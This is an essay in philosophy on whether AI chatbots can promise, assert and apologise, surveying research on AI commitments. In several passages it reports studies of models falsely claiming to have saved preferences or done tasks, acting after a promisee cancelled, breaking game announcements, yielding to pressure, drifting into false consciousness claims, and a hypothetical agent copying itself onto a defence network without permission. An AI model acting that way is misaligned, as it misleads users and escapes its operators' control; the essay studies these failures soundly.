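A customer asks the AI assistant on her accountants' website to correct a spreadsheet. It replies, "I promise to send the corrected file by noon." Noon passes and no file arrives. If a clerk had written that message, she could complain that he broke his promise. Because the AI assistant wrote it, it isn't obvious that anybody promised her anything.

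A *speech act* is something a person does by speaking. J. L. Austin, who began the study of speech acts, pointed out that people use words for much more than describing the world. A judge sentences a defendant, and a parent names a child, by saying certain words. Stating a fact and making a promise are also speech acts, and the speaker is answerable for both. If the clerk tells the customer that column D is wrong, she can ask how he knows, and if he promises her the file, he has to send it.

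A clerk who promises to send a customer a file owes it to her in particular. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy contrasts promises, which we owe only to the person we made them to, with the duty not to harm people, which we owe to everyone. Someone else who read the clerk's message might think badly of him if he didn't send the file, but couldn't demand it or release him from the promise. Promises are also voluntary, and making one seems to create the obligation directly, by an act of will.

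Scanlon (1998), in *Promising*, sets out two common explanations of why the clerk has to keep his word. One is that promising is a social practice and he has a duty to follow its rules. The other is that breaking a promise directly wrongs the person whose expectations it disappoints. The second seems to support our customer's complaint better, since she may have cleared her afternoon for the file regardless of what produced the message. But a ruined afternoon doesn't show that someone wronged her, since a late train can ruin one too. For her to have been wronged, someone must be answerable for what she expected.

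### Can a chatbot even state a fact?

Most philosophical work on machine speech is about assertion, or stating that something is so. That seems the right place to start, because if the assistant can't vouch for "column D is wrong", it is hard to see how it could commit itself to sending a file.

Butlin and Viebahn (2025), in *AI assertion*, set two requirements for assertion. An asserter's outputs must have a descriptive function, which means roughly that they serve to tell people how things are, and the people it talks to must be able to sanction it. A model that has only learned to continue text fails the first requirement, since a false sentence can be just as good a continuation as a true one. If developers train the model further to give correct answers, "column D is wrong" may have a descriptive function, but Butlin and Viebahn think that even this model fails the second requirement.

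The sanctions they have in mind mostly concern reputation. In a passage quoted in Löhr's *Chatbots and Speech Act Responsibility Gaps* (2025), they say that sanctions for asserting might involve three conditions: listeners keep track of the speaker's credibility, the speaker is sensitive to this, and losing credibility is bad for the speaker. They argued that two older chatbots, Google's LaMDA and DeepMind's Sparrow, failed the last condition because these systems had no interests, so nothing could be good or bad for them.

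After noon, the customer can mark the reply as unhelpful and stop using the assistant. The developer may decide to use such feedback to retrain the model, but any improvement would come too late to help her. So she has very little power over the assistant, as Butlin and Viebahn would expect.

It is less clear that losing credibility has to be *bad for* the speaker, as long as the prospect of losing it makes the speaker more careful. Suppose an assistant recorded which customers had caught it in errors, and made weaker claims on subjects where it had often been wrong. Its customers would get most of the benefit of sanctions even if the assistant had no welfare to damage. Requiring that the loss harm the speaker's welfare therefore seems too strong. A developer could probably build a system that meets the weaker requirement that the prospect of the loss influence what the speaker says.

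*LLMs Lack a Theory of Mind and So Can't Perform Speech Acts* (2026) argues on different grounds that chatbots can't promise anything. It claims that language models can't learn or understand causal relations. Understanding other minds requires understanding what causes people to think and act as they do, so on this view the models can't understand other minds, and therefore can't perform speech acts. The argument depends mainly on the first premise, which the paper supports with the views of the computer scientist Judea Pearl. But an assistant might correctly predict that the customer would be angrier about the file if she had cancelled a meeting to wait for it, and we would want to know why this didn't count as some understanding of causes.

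In *Chatting with Bots*, Williams and Bayne (2024) take the objections to chatbot assertion seriously but also think there is a good case for it. They suggest an intermediate category, proto-assertion, based on how assertion develops. A toddler who points and says "dog" is doing something like asserting, though she can't yet defend the claim or understand what is wrong with making it up. On this view, the assistant's remark about column D is similar, and we can learn from it without treating it as the word of a fully responsible speaker.

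This is an attractive description of what chatbots do with facts, but it is harder to apply to the missing file. Parents hold small children to their promises largely to teach them what promising is, and they don't rely on those promises when planning their working day. Even if the assistant made a proto-promise, the customer would still need to know whether it owed her the file.

Mallory (2023), in *Fictionalism about Chatbots*, argues that we treat chatbot output as part of a game of make-believe. He says that the output is literally meaningless according to most theories of meaning, because the chatbot doesn't intend to communicate, doesn't follow linguistic conventions, or uses words that lack the right causal links to things in the world. Yet people learn from chatbots. Mallory explains this by comparing chatbot output to the statement that the town of Crotone is on the arch of the Italian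 boot. Nobody believes that Italy is a boot, but pretending that it is helps us find Crotone. Likewise, the customer can read "column D is wrong" as if a colleague had written it, look at column D and find the error. Mallory limits his claim to the chatbots of his time and allows that later systems might be different.

The pretence works much less well for promises. A make-believe promise creates only a make-believe debt, just as an actor playing a banker who promises someone a loan on stage doesn't owe anyone money. The customer may still benefit from playing along, because if the assistant usually does what it promises, its promise to deliver something by noon is a fairly good forecast. But she would be relying on it as she relies on a train timetable, and if the assistant missed the deadline, she could conclude only that the forecast was wrong.

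### What does promising require that asserting doesn't?

A promise leaves the speaker with something to do later, whereas an assertion only has to be defended if somebody asks. Liberman holds in *The Mental States First Theory of Promising* that to promise is to express that you have resolved to act, and that resolving commits you to acting, all else being equal. Promisers need only purport to have resolved, so a clerk who promises to send a file without meaning to has still promised. A chatbot's lack of a resolution when it says "I promise" therefore doesn't by itself show that it has promised nothing. We have to ask whether it is the kind of thing that could have a resolution and keep it until the time comes to act.

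Many assistants run only when a user writes to them and stop after replying, so they don't do anything at noon. In *Empty Commitments*, Tang, Shen and colleagues (2026) use the title phrase for a promise of later action that nothing in the system's tools or set-up can carry out. Unlike a human promise that fails because of later events, an empty commitment is impossible to keep from the moment the assistant makes it. They tested models with 293 requests, such as reminding the user to pay the rent tomorrow or sending her a summary in the morning. None of their set-ups had a tool for sending files, so our assistant's promise to send a file at noon would have been empty in all of them.

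When four small open models had no tools and no information about when they would run, 45.9% of their replies failed. Most of the failures were empty commitments, and the rest were false claims to have already done something. The true rate may be lower, because the automatic checker flagged some replies that human annotators thought were fine, but it was still at least 31.5% after correcting for this. Just over half of the requests came from templates the researchers wrote, and the models failed about a quarter of the time on requests from real sources. OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol, which also judged the replies, failed in only 4.4% of cases. It mostly told users that it couldn't do what they wanted.

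Better models may therefore make fewer promises they can't keep, but a promise also has to lead to the promised act. When Tang and colleagues gave the small models a scheduler, the models sometimes said they would remind the user at nine but didn't set the reminder. Once the reminder is set, the assistant doesn't need to remember its promise, roughly as a company that has signed a loan can rely on its accounts department to make the payments.

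A chatbot must also keep track of whom it made a promise to. In *Who May Release an Agent's Promise?* (2026), Wei, Shen and colleagues had an assistant promise a member of an office chat that it would do something they had asked for, such as book a room once the agenda was final. Later, either that person or a colleague cancelled the request. The assistant was supposed to drop the promise if the person who had asked cancelled, but keep it or check if a colleague did, since the promise wasn't the colleague's to cancel.

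Qwen3.5-9B, a small open model, went ahead in 69% of runs after the person it had promised told it not to, acknowledging the cancellation and then acting anyway a few turns later. GPT-6.1 Sol never made that mistake, but it dropped its promise in 83% of runs when a colleague directly told it to. An extra paragraph of instructions about who may cancel largely solved this for GPT-6.1 Sol but did not stop the small model from ignoring cancellations. So the larger model could apply the rule when given it, but otherwise treated a promise much like any other request, which the latest speaker could change. This misunderstands promising, because a promise is owed to a particular person and a third party can't cancel it on their behalf without authority.

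It also matters whether both sides take the words as a promise. In *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had nine leading models play six standard games in which players announce a move but can then make a different one. The models departed from the announced move in about 56.6% of scenarios. But a poker player who says "I'm going to fold" and then raises hasn't usually broken a promise. A second paper from the group, *When Agents Lie* (2026), reports that some models treat announcements as binding while others treat them as cheap talk, the economists' term for messages that have no direct effect on payoffs and bind nobody. Our customer's case is much clearer, because the assistant used the word "promise" and she had good reason to take it literally.

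Engineers sometimes use "promise" in a weaker sense. *Cooperation in Human and Machine Agents* (Burgess, 2026) applies Promise Theory to people, hardware and software. In this theory, a promise is an agent's declaration of what it intends to do and carries no obligation. The assistant may well have made a promise of that kind, but it doesn't entitle the customer to anything.

### Did the accountants promise?

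If the assistant didn't promise in the full sense, perhaps it spoke for somebody who did. Löhr quotes several versions of this proxy account. Philip Nickel wrote in 2013 that responsibility for artificial speech lies with persons or companies, or else with nobody, and that it is absurd to hold a computer to a promise. Green and Michel wrote in 2022 that language systems perform speech acts on behalf of the engineers who designed them, and that the people, groups or companies behind the systems are responsible.

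In our exchange, the engineers are poor candidates for having made the promise. Someone who helped train the model two years ago has never heard of the customer or her spreadsheet, and it would be odd to say that this engineer had promised to send it. The accounting firm is a much better candidate. It put the assistant on its website to deal with customers, who reasonably take the assistant's answers to be the firm's, as they would a receptionist's. Whatever a court would decide, it is natural to say that the firm promised the file through its assistant and now owes it to the customer.

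Löhr accepts this for simple cases. If you order chocolate from Amazon through Alexa and socks arrive, Amazon owes you the chocolate, and Alexa is only a more talkative "order" button. He thinks the account breaks down for systems that go on learning after people buy them. He uses a 2004 example by Andreas Matthias, in which a lift learns the traffic patterns of an office building and one day strands an executive on the 34th floor, making him miss an important meeting. It is hard to blame the manufacturer for that particular delay, because it couldn't have predicted or prevented it.

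Löhr imagines an "Alexa 2.0" that runs a household and adapts to its user for about a year. The manual warns that it will make mistakes while it learns. You come home to cold food because Alexa didn't turn on the oven at six as you asked, or you find that it didn't buy you a newly released product as it had promised. You complain to Amazon, whose technicians inspect the system and find that it is working as designed. Amazon would be responsible if the product were defective, but it isn't, and Amazon can't tell you why Alexa failed to buy what it promised. So Amazon's obligations differ from the ones that Alexa's words seem to create, and nobody appears to have those. Löhr calls this a *speech act responsibility gap*.

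Some philosophers deny that self-driving cars and lifts create responsibility gaps. They say these cases are just accidents, in which we shouldn't expect to find anyone to blame. Löhr thinks this reply doesn't work for speech. We can describe a car crash fully without mentioning obligations, but saying that Alexa broke a promise implies that someone owed the user something, and we have no other way to describe what it did.

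He concludes that we must either deny that chatbots speak at all or widen our notion of responsibility so that chatbots themselves can owe us things. He prefers the second option, and thinks the first would leave us with no language for what chatbots are doing.

The weakest step seems to be the inference that Amazon owes nothing because it lacks control. People often owe things that they can't fully control, and although a lack of control may excuse them from blame, it doesn't usually cancel the obligation. A builder who promises to finish in June still owes the work in June if his suppliers let him down. A firm that lets a trainee answer the phones owes its callers what he promises them in the course of his job, even though nobody can predict exactly what he will say.

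In Löhr's example, Amazon doesn't owe the user a hot dinner, mainly because of the manual. By warning buyers that Alexa will get things wrong for a year, Amazon declines in advance to stand behind what Alexa says, much like a friend who tells you that he means to come but may change his mind. No one has promised the user a dinner, so no one owes it. The accountants could try the same thing with a notice under the chat window saying that the assistant's promises don't bind the firm. Customers who read the notice would rely on the assistant less, and customers who missed it could complain that the firm had let software say "I promise" to them while refusing to stand behind it. That complaint is against the firm, so there is still someone to answer it.

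Löhr agrees that Amazon owes the chocolate to the person who ordered it, so a company can evidently owe something to one customer and not to everybody else. The fact that promises are owed to particular people therefore doesn't support his view.

His claim is much more convincing when there is no organisation behind the words. Suppose the customer had downloaded an open model and was running it on her own laptop, and it promised her the corrected file by noon. The accountants are not involved, the developer doesn't know she exists, and the model could only be speaking for the customer herself. On a proxy account, she would then be promising herself a file. Nickel's "nobody at all" seems the right answer here, so the proxy account does fail for some promises.

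But saying that the laptop hasn't promised anything may not be as bad as Löhr thinks. People say that a cash machine refused their card, or that the satnav thinks they are in a field, without finding either machine mysterious. We could describe the laptop's message, imperfectly, as a proto-assertion, a move in a game of make-believe, or an unreliable forecast. Any of these descriptions would help the customer more than insisting that somebody must owe her the file.

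### Making demands of a machine

Widening responsibility would have to give the customer something she doesn't already have. Fleig-Goldstein (2026), in *Meta-Reflective Capacities, Normative Commitments, and Responsible AI*, argues that an AI system can be accountable if it is committed strongly enough to the relevant norms, and that researchers can test by experiment whether it is. Roughly, the system must be able to maintain its performance towards a goal by changing itself in the right ways. An assistant that noticed the missed deadline, sent the file at one o'clock and scheduled its later promises properly would be a better candidate for accountability than one that only agreed that deadlines matter.

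Stephen Darwall's work on moral demands suggests that this would not be enough. If a stranger is standing on your foot, you can demand that he move without persuading him that the world would be better with less foot pain, assuming that he can recognise your right to make that demand and act on it. Van der Rijt, Coelho Mollo and Vaassen (2025), in *AI Mimicry and Human Dignity*, apply this to chatbots. When the customer types "You promised, so where is my file?", she treats the assistant as an equal who can recognise her claim. They think it can't, and that she fails, in a small way, to respect herself by treating it as if it could.

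Monti (2026), in *On the Discourse Ethics of Large Language Models*, reaches a similar conclusion from the work of Jürgen Habermas. Habermas holds that speakers implicitly claim that what they say is true, appropriate and sincere, and must be ready to defend those claims. They show their sincerity by acting consistently with what they say they think or intend. Monti argues that chatbots have no inner states for their actions to be consistent with, so they can perform communication very well without being partners in it.

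Both arguments largely assume that chatbots lack the relevant mental states, so they will not persuade anyone who doubts that. The charge against the customer also seems harsh. She may be typing "you promised" because complaints in that box reach the firm, just as a person can shout at a recorded message in the hope that someone is listening. In that case her demand is addressed to the accountants, who can recognise it. But the point about reciprocity is a serious problem for Löhr. He wants the chatbot to owe things personally to its user, and it is personal obligations that most require the one who owes them to be able to recognise the other person's claim.

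Suppose the assistant answers her complaint with "I'm so sorry I let you down. I take full responsibility, and it won't happen again." Magnus, Buccella and D'Cruz argue in *Chatbot apologies* (2025) that this isn't a real apology. They compare such messages with the philosopher Nick Smith's description of the most serious kind of apology, in which the wrongdoer admits what happened, accepts blame, feels regret and commits to doing better, among other things. Most human apologies fall short of this too, so it can't be a minimum standard. But Magnus et al. also argue that current chatbots can't apologise even in a modest way, because they lack first-person attitudes and can't take part in repairing a relationship.

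They also explain why make-believe works even less well here than it does for facts. Pretending that the assistant has asserted something can help the customer find a real error in column D, but pretending that it is sorry only tells her more about the imaginary person she is talking to. The promise of the file falls between the two, because it contains a forecast that she can check at noon.

Part of Magnus and colleagues' case depends on features that developers can change. Many chatbots, they note, forget a conversation when the user closes it, and so can't follow through on any resolution to improve, but some systems now keep records between conversations. Their observation that chatbots apologise to almost anyone who complains seems more telling. They told Microsoft's Copilot that an earlier wrong answer had cost them $130, without saying what the answer was. Copilot apologised at once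 and offered to help put things right, though it had no way of knowing whether it had done anything wrong. They suggest that a better chatbot might decline to apologise when it had made no mistake, and give credible signs that it would avoid similar errors in future, but they still wouldn't count its words as a genuine apology.

"It won't happen again" is itself a promise, and the assistant can't keep it any more than it could send the file, but the accountants can. If one of the partners rings the customer, apologises for the firm, sends the spreadsheet and explains what they have changed, she has an apology from people who can make sure the next file arrives on time.

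## Can current AI systems stand by what they say?

The accountants could fulfil the assistant's promise because they knew what it had said, were still in business the next day and could send a file. An assistant would need much the same things to keep its own promises. Developers can give it some of them, such as a memory, a scheduler and a tool for sending files. Whether it would then stand by what it says depends on what counts as the assistant and on how models behave after they have said something, which researchers have begun to test.

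Suppose a caterer's AI assistant tells a customer on Monday, "I'll hold the price at £40 a head until Friday." The customer accepts on Thursday. By then Monday's conversation is closed, thousands of copies of the same model have been talking to other people, and the caterer has switched to a newer version. Does anything remain that could treat the price as its own promise?

### What said "I'll hold the price"?

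In *How to Count AIs*, Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) use a story set in 2030 to show how hard this question could become. An AI assistant offers to speed up someone's home internet. It makes seventeen copies of itself and enlists models from other companies, and together they end up using a defence contractor's network without permission. When the FBI arrives three months later, some of the agents no longer exist, and nobody can say which one approved the connection. Arbel and colleagues think the law will need both "thin" identification, which connects each AI action to a responsible human, and "thick" identification, which picks out AI agents themselves as lasting units with coherent goals.

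The customer needs only thin identification if the caterer honours the price. We need thick identification to ask whether the assistant could honour it, and there are several candidates.

| What might be bound | When the conversation ends | When many copies run at once | When a new version takes over |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model's weights | They stay the same, with no trace of the promise | All copies share them, and so does every other customer's assistant | The caterer stops using them |
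| One instance | It stops, but can resume if someone kept the transcript | Only copies that have the transcript can know of the promise | The new model can read the transcript but works out its own response to it |
| The persona | It reappears in the next conversation without the promise | It appears in every conversation at the same time | It may keep its name and manner, if the developers want it to |
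| The product, with its memory and instructions | The promise survives if the product recorded it | Any copy that checks the record can act on it | The record survives, and the new model has to act on it |

The weights are the numbers that a model acquires in training. They last longest, but they don't change during a conversation, so they hold no record of Monday's promise. They also produce such different behavior in different conversations that it is hard to attribute one set of beliefs and goals to them. The promise is no easier to attribute to the hardware, because successive messages in one conversation may go to servers in different states, and a single chip may process many conversations in parallel.

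The philosopher David Chalmers, in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, argues that we talk to "quasi-agents", which have something like beliefs and desires. He thinks they are virtual entities, each bound to the memory of a particular conversation. His view differs slightly from the view that we talk to an instance. For example, if a service switches models halfway through a customer's conversation, Chalmers would say that the customer is still talking to the same quasi-agent. Beckmann and Butlin (2026), in *Where is the Mind?*, think she has talked to two minds in succession, if she has talked to any, because the second model can't take over the first one's internal states.

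Jonathan Birch, another philosopher, doubts that anything persists even from one step of a conversation to the next. A model runs again for every word or part of a word it produces. Birch thinks that only the transcript and the similarity of the weights connect these runs, which seems to him far too little to make up a lasting individual. Beckmann and Butlin reply that a large amount of stored internal information also connects the runs.

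This dispute matters a lot for whether an AI system can be harmed, but less for the £40. A company still owes a loan after the officers who signed it have retired. Their successors needn't remember the signing or share any mental states with them, because the loan is in the books and paying recorded debts is part of their job. If Birch is right that only a transcript and similar weights connect one moment of a chatbot to the next, the chatbot is roughly like a firm whose new clerks have the files and the same training as the old ones.

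So the best candidate is the product, including its memory, its instructions and whatever model is currently running it. But it is a good candidate only if, like a firm whose debts persist, it has a record of the promise and is disposed to act on it. It also needs some control over prices, which in our example belongs to the caterer. Arbel and colleagues propose a special kind of corporation that AI systems would run. It would own property and make contracts in its own name, so its obligations could outlast any particular AI system working for it.

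If two copies of an AI system both have the record of a promised refund, the customer might get it twice, or not at all because each leaves it to the other. Firms already handle this problem by assigning the refund to a particular clerk and marking the entry as paid. An AI product needs a similar arrangement, and making each copy more conscientious wouldn't be enough.

### Promises and personas

Most customers probably have the persona in mind, the helpful character who greets them by name and seems the same from day to day. Beckmann and Butlin define a persona as a stable pattern of dispositions that we can recognise on different occasions and interpret as a character with fairly coherent beliefs, values and traits. They take seriously two views on which personas mark the boundaries between minds. On one, a mind lasts only as long as a single persona is active in a single conversation. On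 the other, every appearance of a persona in a given model belongs to the same mind.

Neither view settles who owes the customer the price. If a persona is one mind across thousands of conversations, it has made thousands of promises, each of which it can't recall in most of its conversations. If a new mind begins whenever the persona changes, a promise could lapse in the middle of a chat. Beckmann and Butlin compare such changes to the case of Phineas Gage, the railway worker whose personality changed drastically after an iron rod went through his brain. People said he was "no longer Gage", but presumably nobody thought this cancelled his debts.

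The promise is still more likely to be kept if the persona is scrupulous, but a new version may change the persona's character in ways nobody intended. Beckmann and Butlin describe an experiment in which researchers trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of insecure code. The model then began to give violent and deceptive advice in conversations unrelated to code, while a comparison model trained on secure code did not. A firm that replaced all its staff overnight would take a similar risk, even if the new staff had the same files.

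A model doesn't determine on its own what "I" refers to, either. Murray Shanahan, who helped to develop the idea that chatbots play roles, suggests that the reference may vary with context. *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (2025) found that models accessed directly through their developers' interfaces lacked a stable sense of which model they were. When the researchers added one line to the instructions telling each model its true identity, the model strongly associated its own name with "me". This needn't worry the customer, because a new receptionist also has to be told which firm she speaks for. But it means that the operator's instructions partly determine whose promise the assistant takes itself to be making.

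### How a sentence affects what comes after it

A language model writes in small pieces called tokens, and it calculates each one from everything in its context, including the operator's instructions, the customer's messages and its own earlier replies. If a sales assistant built on the model writes "I'll hold the price at £40", that sentence becomes part of the input for what it writes next. When the customer asks for an invoice later in the conversation, the promise makes the assistant more likely to charge £40, but doesn't guarantee that it will.

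The model also stores some of its internal processing of each earlier token and uses it to produce later ones. Beckmann and Butlin calculate that when Llama 3 70B, a fairly small model by current standards, predicts what follows the 101st token of a text, it can use 64,000 separate connections to the previous 100 tokens (8 in each of 80 layers for every earlier token).

They ran a small experiment to see whether these stored states matter. They took a conversation in which the open model Qwen 3 32B had come to describe itself as a conscious being, and altered the stored states for the model's earlier replies while leaving the words unchanged. When they asked "who are you?" ten times, the original version called itself a "ghost in the machine" every time and the altered one called itself a "language model" every time. This is a preliminary result from one model, and it concerns character rather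 than promises, but it suggests that an instance's earlier statements influence it through more than their words.

A model can also have something like an intention that it hasn't put into words. In an experiment that Beckmann and Butlin describe, Claude had to write a line rhyming with "He saw a carrot and had to grab it." Researchers found that a representation of the word "rabbit" became active before Claude started the line and guided the words leading up to the rhyme. If another model took over after the first two words, "His hunger", it would have those words but not the plan, and might finish with "habit" instead.

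But if Claude had first written "I'm going to end this line with 'rabbit'," the second model could have read that and done it. An intention put into words can be handed over, even to a model with completely different internal states. Companies routinely depend on this. As Pettit pointed out, a company forms an attitude only when its members subscribe to some form of words, so it has no unstated intentions that a new manager could miss.

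A commitment still has to reach the instance that is meant to keep it. An instance that starts on Thursday with a blank context has no access to what was said on Monday unless the product gives it the transcript, a memory entry or a booking record. Tang and colleagues found that small models often go wrong when making the record. When users asked models without memory to remember something for next time, about 80% of the replies contained a commitment. Giving the models a memory tool helped, but they still falsely claimed to have saved a preference in 10.4% of their replies. GPT-6.1 Sol made no false claims of this kind in 5,860 replies across all the set-ups, though it also judged the replies.

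Even with a perfect record of what Monday's instance said, Thursday's instance would still need to treat "the price is £40 until Friday" as a commitment to honour and not just as a fact about the past.

### Do stated values predict choices?

Economists distinguish between stated preferences, which people express when asked, and revealed preferences, which their choices show. *Alignment Revisited* (2025) applies the distinction to language models by comparing the principles they endorse in general terms with their decisions in detailed scenarios.

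*Will AI Tell Lies to Save Sick Children?* (2025) found that the values GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet favored when asked did not match the values they favored in their choices. The paper ranked each model's values first by asking it to choose between pairs of them, and then by what it chose to do in a set of risky dilemmas. The correlation between the two rankings, which would be 1 if they were identical and 0 if they were unrelated, was −0.115 for GPT-4o and −0.318 for Claude. For both models, privacy came fourteenth in the first ranking and first in the second.

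The models' choices were also more consistent than their statements. On a scale where 1 means perfect agreement, Claude scored 0.762 for consistency across dilemmas set in different contexts, but only 0.550 across differently worded questions about its values. The gap was smaller for GPT-4o (0.692 against 0.629). So these models had fairly steady priorities, but asking the models about them was a poor way to find out what those priorities were. Both models are now old, and newer ones might do better.

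*Strangers to Themselves* (2026) suggests that newer and larger models still have a related problem. It tests whether a model's description of its own behavior is specific to that model. A model's answers about itself predicted its behavior with a score of +0.24. Answers about what capable AI agents do in general predicted it about as well (+0.28), and other models' answers about themselves predicted it better (+0.35). Each model's answers fitted its own behavior only 0.02 better than they fitted that of other models. Leading models were better than smaller ones at predicting how AI assistants behave, but no better at identifying which tendencies were their own.

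These studies show that a model's answers about itself are poor reports, but not that the model can't be held to them. Someone who fills in a questionnaire about her values hasn't promised anybody anything, and if she then forgets her answers, they can't guide what she does. A model that faces a dilemma without its earlier answers in its context is in the same position. To learn about avowal, we need to know what a model does when it can still see its earlier answers.

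*Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* (2026) describes a design that separates the two cases. The model first answers questions about its attitudes and its intention to perform a specific action, then gets a task where it can perform that action. Its answers are still in its context in one condition and come from a different session in another. Nobody tells it to be consistent. The researchers treat the first condition as the easiest test, since a model that ignores intentions stated in its context is unlikely to act on ones stated elsewhere. In people, intentions measured this way correlate with behavior at about 0.47, so people are far from perfectly consistent too.

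The researchers are cautious about consistency within a single context, because it might come from mere priming rather than a lasting disposition. That caution makes sense in a study of personality, but for avowal, the influence of the earlier statement is what matters. If a friend comes on Friday because she remembers saying she would, we don't count the influence of that memory against her.

Keeping one's word is still different from repeating whatever text is in the context. We could test for the difference by attributing the same sentence to the model in some runs and to a stranger in others. A model that follows the sentence equally in both cases is probably just continuing the text. We could also release the model from its commitment and see whether it stops. If the customer says on Wednesday that she has found another caterer, an assistant that understands its promise will stop holding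 the price for her.

### Promises in repeated games

Games in which agents announce their moves come closer to testing commitment. In *When Agents Lie*, Shi and colleagues had groups of five AI agents play six games of ten rounds each. In every round, each agent wrote a private plan, made a public announcement and then chose its move. It then rated the others' trustworthiness from 1 to 5, and saw these ratings again when planning the next round. The models were GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6 and Llama 4 Maverick, with twenty trials of each arrangement.

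No model was reliably honest or dishonest. With five copies of the same model playing together, the rates of broken announcements ranged as follows:

| Model | Lowest rate | Highest rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 15.3% (Weakest Link) | 96.7% (Diner's Dilemma) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0% (Weakest Link) | 61.9% (Volunteer's Dilemma) |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 10.2% (Tragedy of the Commons) | 98.6% (El Farol Bar) |

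In Weakest Link, everyone's reward depends on the player who makes the least effort, so it helps if people do what they announced. In the Diner's Dilemma, the group splits a restaurant bill equally, so each diner is tempted to order something expensive at the others' cost. After announcing that they would order the cheap meal, the GPT agents nearly always ordered the expensive one. Llama's agents broke almost as many announcements (98.4%), but they announced the expensive meal and then ordered the cheap one. They earned 2.99 points each, almost the best result the group could get, compared with GPT's 2.00.

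Nobody would feel cheated by a fellow diner who ordered something cheaper than she had announced. The number of announcements an agent breaks is therefore a poor measure of whether it wronged anyone. It is a better measure of whether others could plan around what the agent said. Llama's announcements in this game were misleading, even though it behaved considerately.

Some of the behavior changed over repeated rounds. Claude broke all its announcements in the first round of the Diner's Dilemma, 6% in the second, and between 12% and 28% after that. The trust scores that Claude's agents gave each other rose from 1.00 to 2.92. In a game about contributing to a shared pool, both GPT and Claude went from breaking nearly all their announcements to breaking fewer than one in ten. But GPT got worse in the Volunteer's Dilemma, where everyone loses unless somebody makes a sacrifice. It broke 10% of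 its announcements in the first round and over 30% by the fifth, perhaps because it learned that somebody else would volunteer. Shi et al. acknowledge that the improvements might come from sensitivity to the prompt rather than real learning.

The improvements are encouraging, because there is little reason to rely on a speaker's word unless the prospect of losing trust influences what she does. In some games, the record of past rounds seems to have influenced the models in this way. But the experimenters supplied the record, and each trial had its own memory. The prospect of losing trust will not influence the caterer's assistant if every customer meets a new instance that has never seen a complaint.

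In Shi and colleagues' first study, models played each game only once, and the researchers assigned the announcements so that every model would face the same choices. The study therefore tests something slightly different from whether models stand by what they themselves say. Each model was in the position of a clerk who inherits a promise from her predecessor. A clerk in a firm should keep that promise, but the models had much less reason to keep theirs, because announcements in these games were only cheap talk.

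The researchers also had GPT-5.1 read the reasoning behind 20,428 of these broken announcements and rate how much awareness of the breach it showed. Most of the models usually didn't acknowledge in their reasoning that they were going back on an announcement. They seem to have worked out the best move without considering the announcement. This looks more like failing to notice a commitment than like lying. A product could address it by asking the model, before it acts, whether anyone is relying on an earlier statement.

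These games had invented payoffs, and no customer had turned down another caterer, relying on a model's promise. The results don't establish how the same models would behave in a real negotiation, where a promise is often explicit and there may be a contract. They do show that a model's honesty in one setting is a poor guide to its honesty in another. In mixed groups, the models' disagreement about whether announcements were binding also led to payoff gaps that lasted from the first round through the tenth.

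### Reasons or pressure?

Someone who avows an intention may still change her mind, but her listener will expect her to have a reason. Suppose the customer asks the caterer's AI assistant whether a dish contains nuts, and it says no. If she then shows it the recipe, which includes almonds, it should change its answer. If she only says "Are you sure? I think it does", it should check its answer and keep it if it was right.

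In *Are conversational large language models speakers?*, Piwek (2024) connects this to the philosopher Robert Brandom's account of language as a game of giving and asking for reasons. In this game, a speaker who asserts something commits herself to not contradicting it and can be challenged on it. Piwek asked two chatbots to multiply large numbers and then disputed their answers. Gemini always agreed that he was right, even when he clearly wasn't. ChatGPT, running GPT-4o, offered to recalculate each time. He concluded that neither behaved like a speaker who cares about her contribution to the conversation.

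That seems unfair to ChatGPT, since recalculating is a good response to the first challenge, though by the fourth it looks like a stock phrase. The tests were also informal and date from July 2024, so they are weak evidence about today's models. They do illustrate well the difference between yielding and being persuaded, which counting how often a model changes its answer would not reveal. A proper experiment would challenge both right and wrong answers, sometimes with a real reason and sometimes with mere insistence, and check whether the model changed its answer only when it should.

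More recent evidence concerns pressure that builds up over a whole conversation. Beckmann and Butlin describe work by Lu and colleagues (2026), who mapped how open models represent 275 characters. The main difference was between characters like the usual helpful assistant and more exotic ones such as ghosts and demons. When a user gradually encouraged Qwen 3 32B to focus on its own experience, the model drifted away from the assistant end and began to claim that it was conscious. The claims disappeared when the researchers stopped the internal drift. The model had changed its view without much reason, since being invited to attend to your experience isn't a reason to believe that you have any. Other researchers have found that carefully constructed conversations can push models into a malicious persona, from which it is difficult to bring them back.

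A lender can accept a borrower who changes her plans for good reasons, because the lender can often guess what those reasons might be. It is much harder to allow for someone who changes her plans whenever another person, who may not even be the one she made the promise to, presses her for long enough. Wei and colleagues observed a mild example in ordinary office work, where GPT-6.1 Sol tended to drop a promise when a colleague of the promisee told it to.

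Pressure is therefore a more serious threat to promises than to factual claims. The customer can check the recipe if the assistant gives in about the almonds, but if it gives in to another customer who offers more for her date, she may not find out until the day of her party.

### Must a speaker know its own mind?

In *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making*, Freedman and Toni (2026) tested whether models can say what drives their decisions. In one task, a model had to choose between two drugs, each rated low, medium or high for efficacy, safety, durability and how easily patients could stick to the treatment, and name the factor that mattered most. They tested four model families, each with and without extended reasoning, and repeated the exercise with policies and software.

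They then worked out from each model's choices how much weight it gave to each factor. If *p* is the probability that it chooses option A, their formula is

log(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = *b*₀ + *b*₁*d*₁ + *b*₂*d*₂ + *b*₃*d*₃ + *b*₄*d*₄

Each *d* is the number of levels by which A beats B on one factor, from −2 to 2, and each *b* is the weight of that factor. They estimated the weights from 400 problems and tested them on 100 new ones. They treated the factor whose *b* × *d* most favoured the predicted option as the real driver of the decision.

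The formula correctly predicted 80.4% of the new choices, so the models were not choosing at random. But the factor a model named matched the one the formula picked out only 61.0% of the time. This rate ranged from 36.8% for GPT-5-nano choosing software without extended reasoning to 85.2% for GPT-5-mini choosing policies with extended reasoning. When the researchers replaced durability with an irrelevant factor, such as the symmetry of the packaging, models almost never named that factor.

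Some of the mismatches may be due to the formula rather than the models. It is a simplified reconstruction that gets about a fifth of the choices wrong, so it may sometimes misidentify what drove a choice. Even so, it would be unwise to rely on a model's explanation of why it recommended one drug over another.

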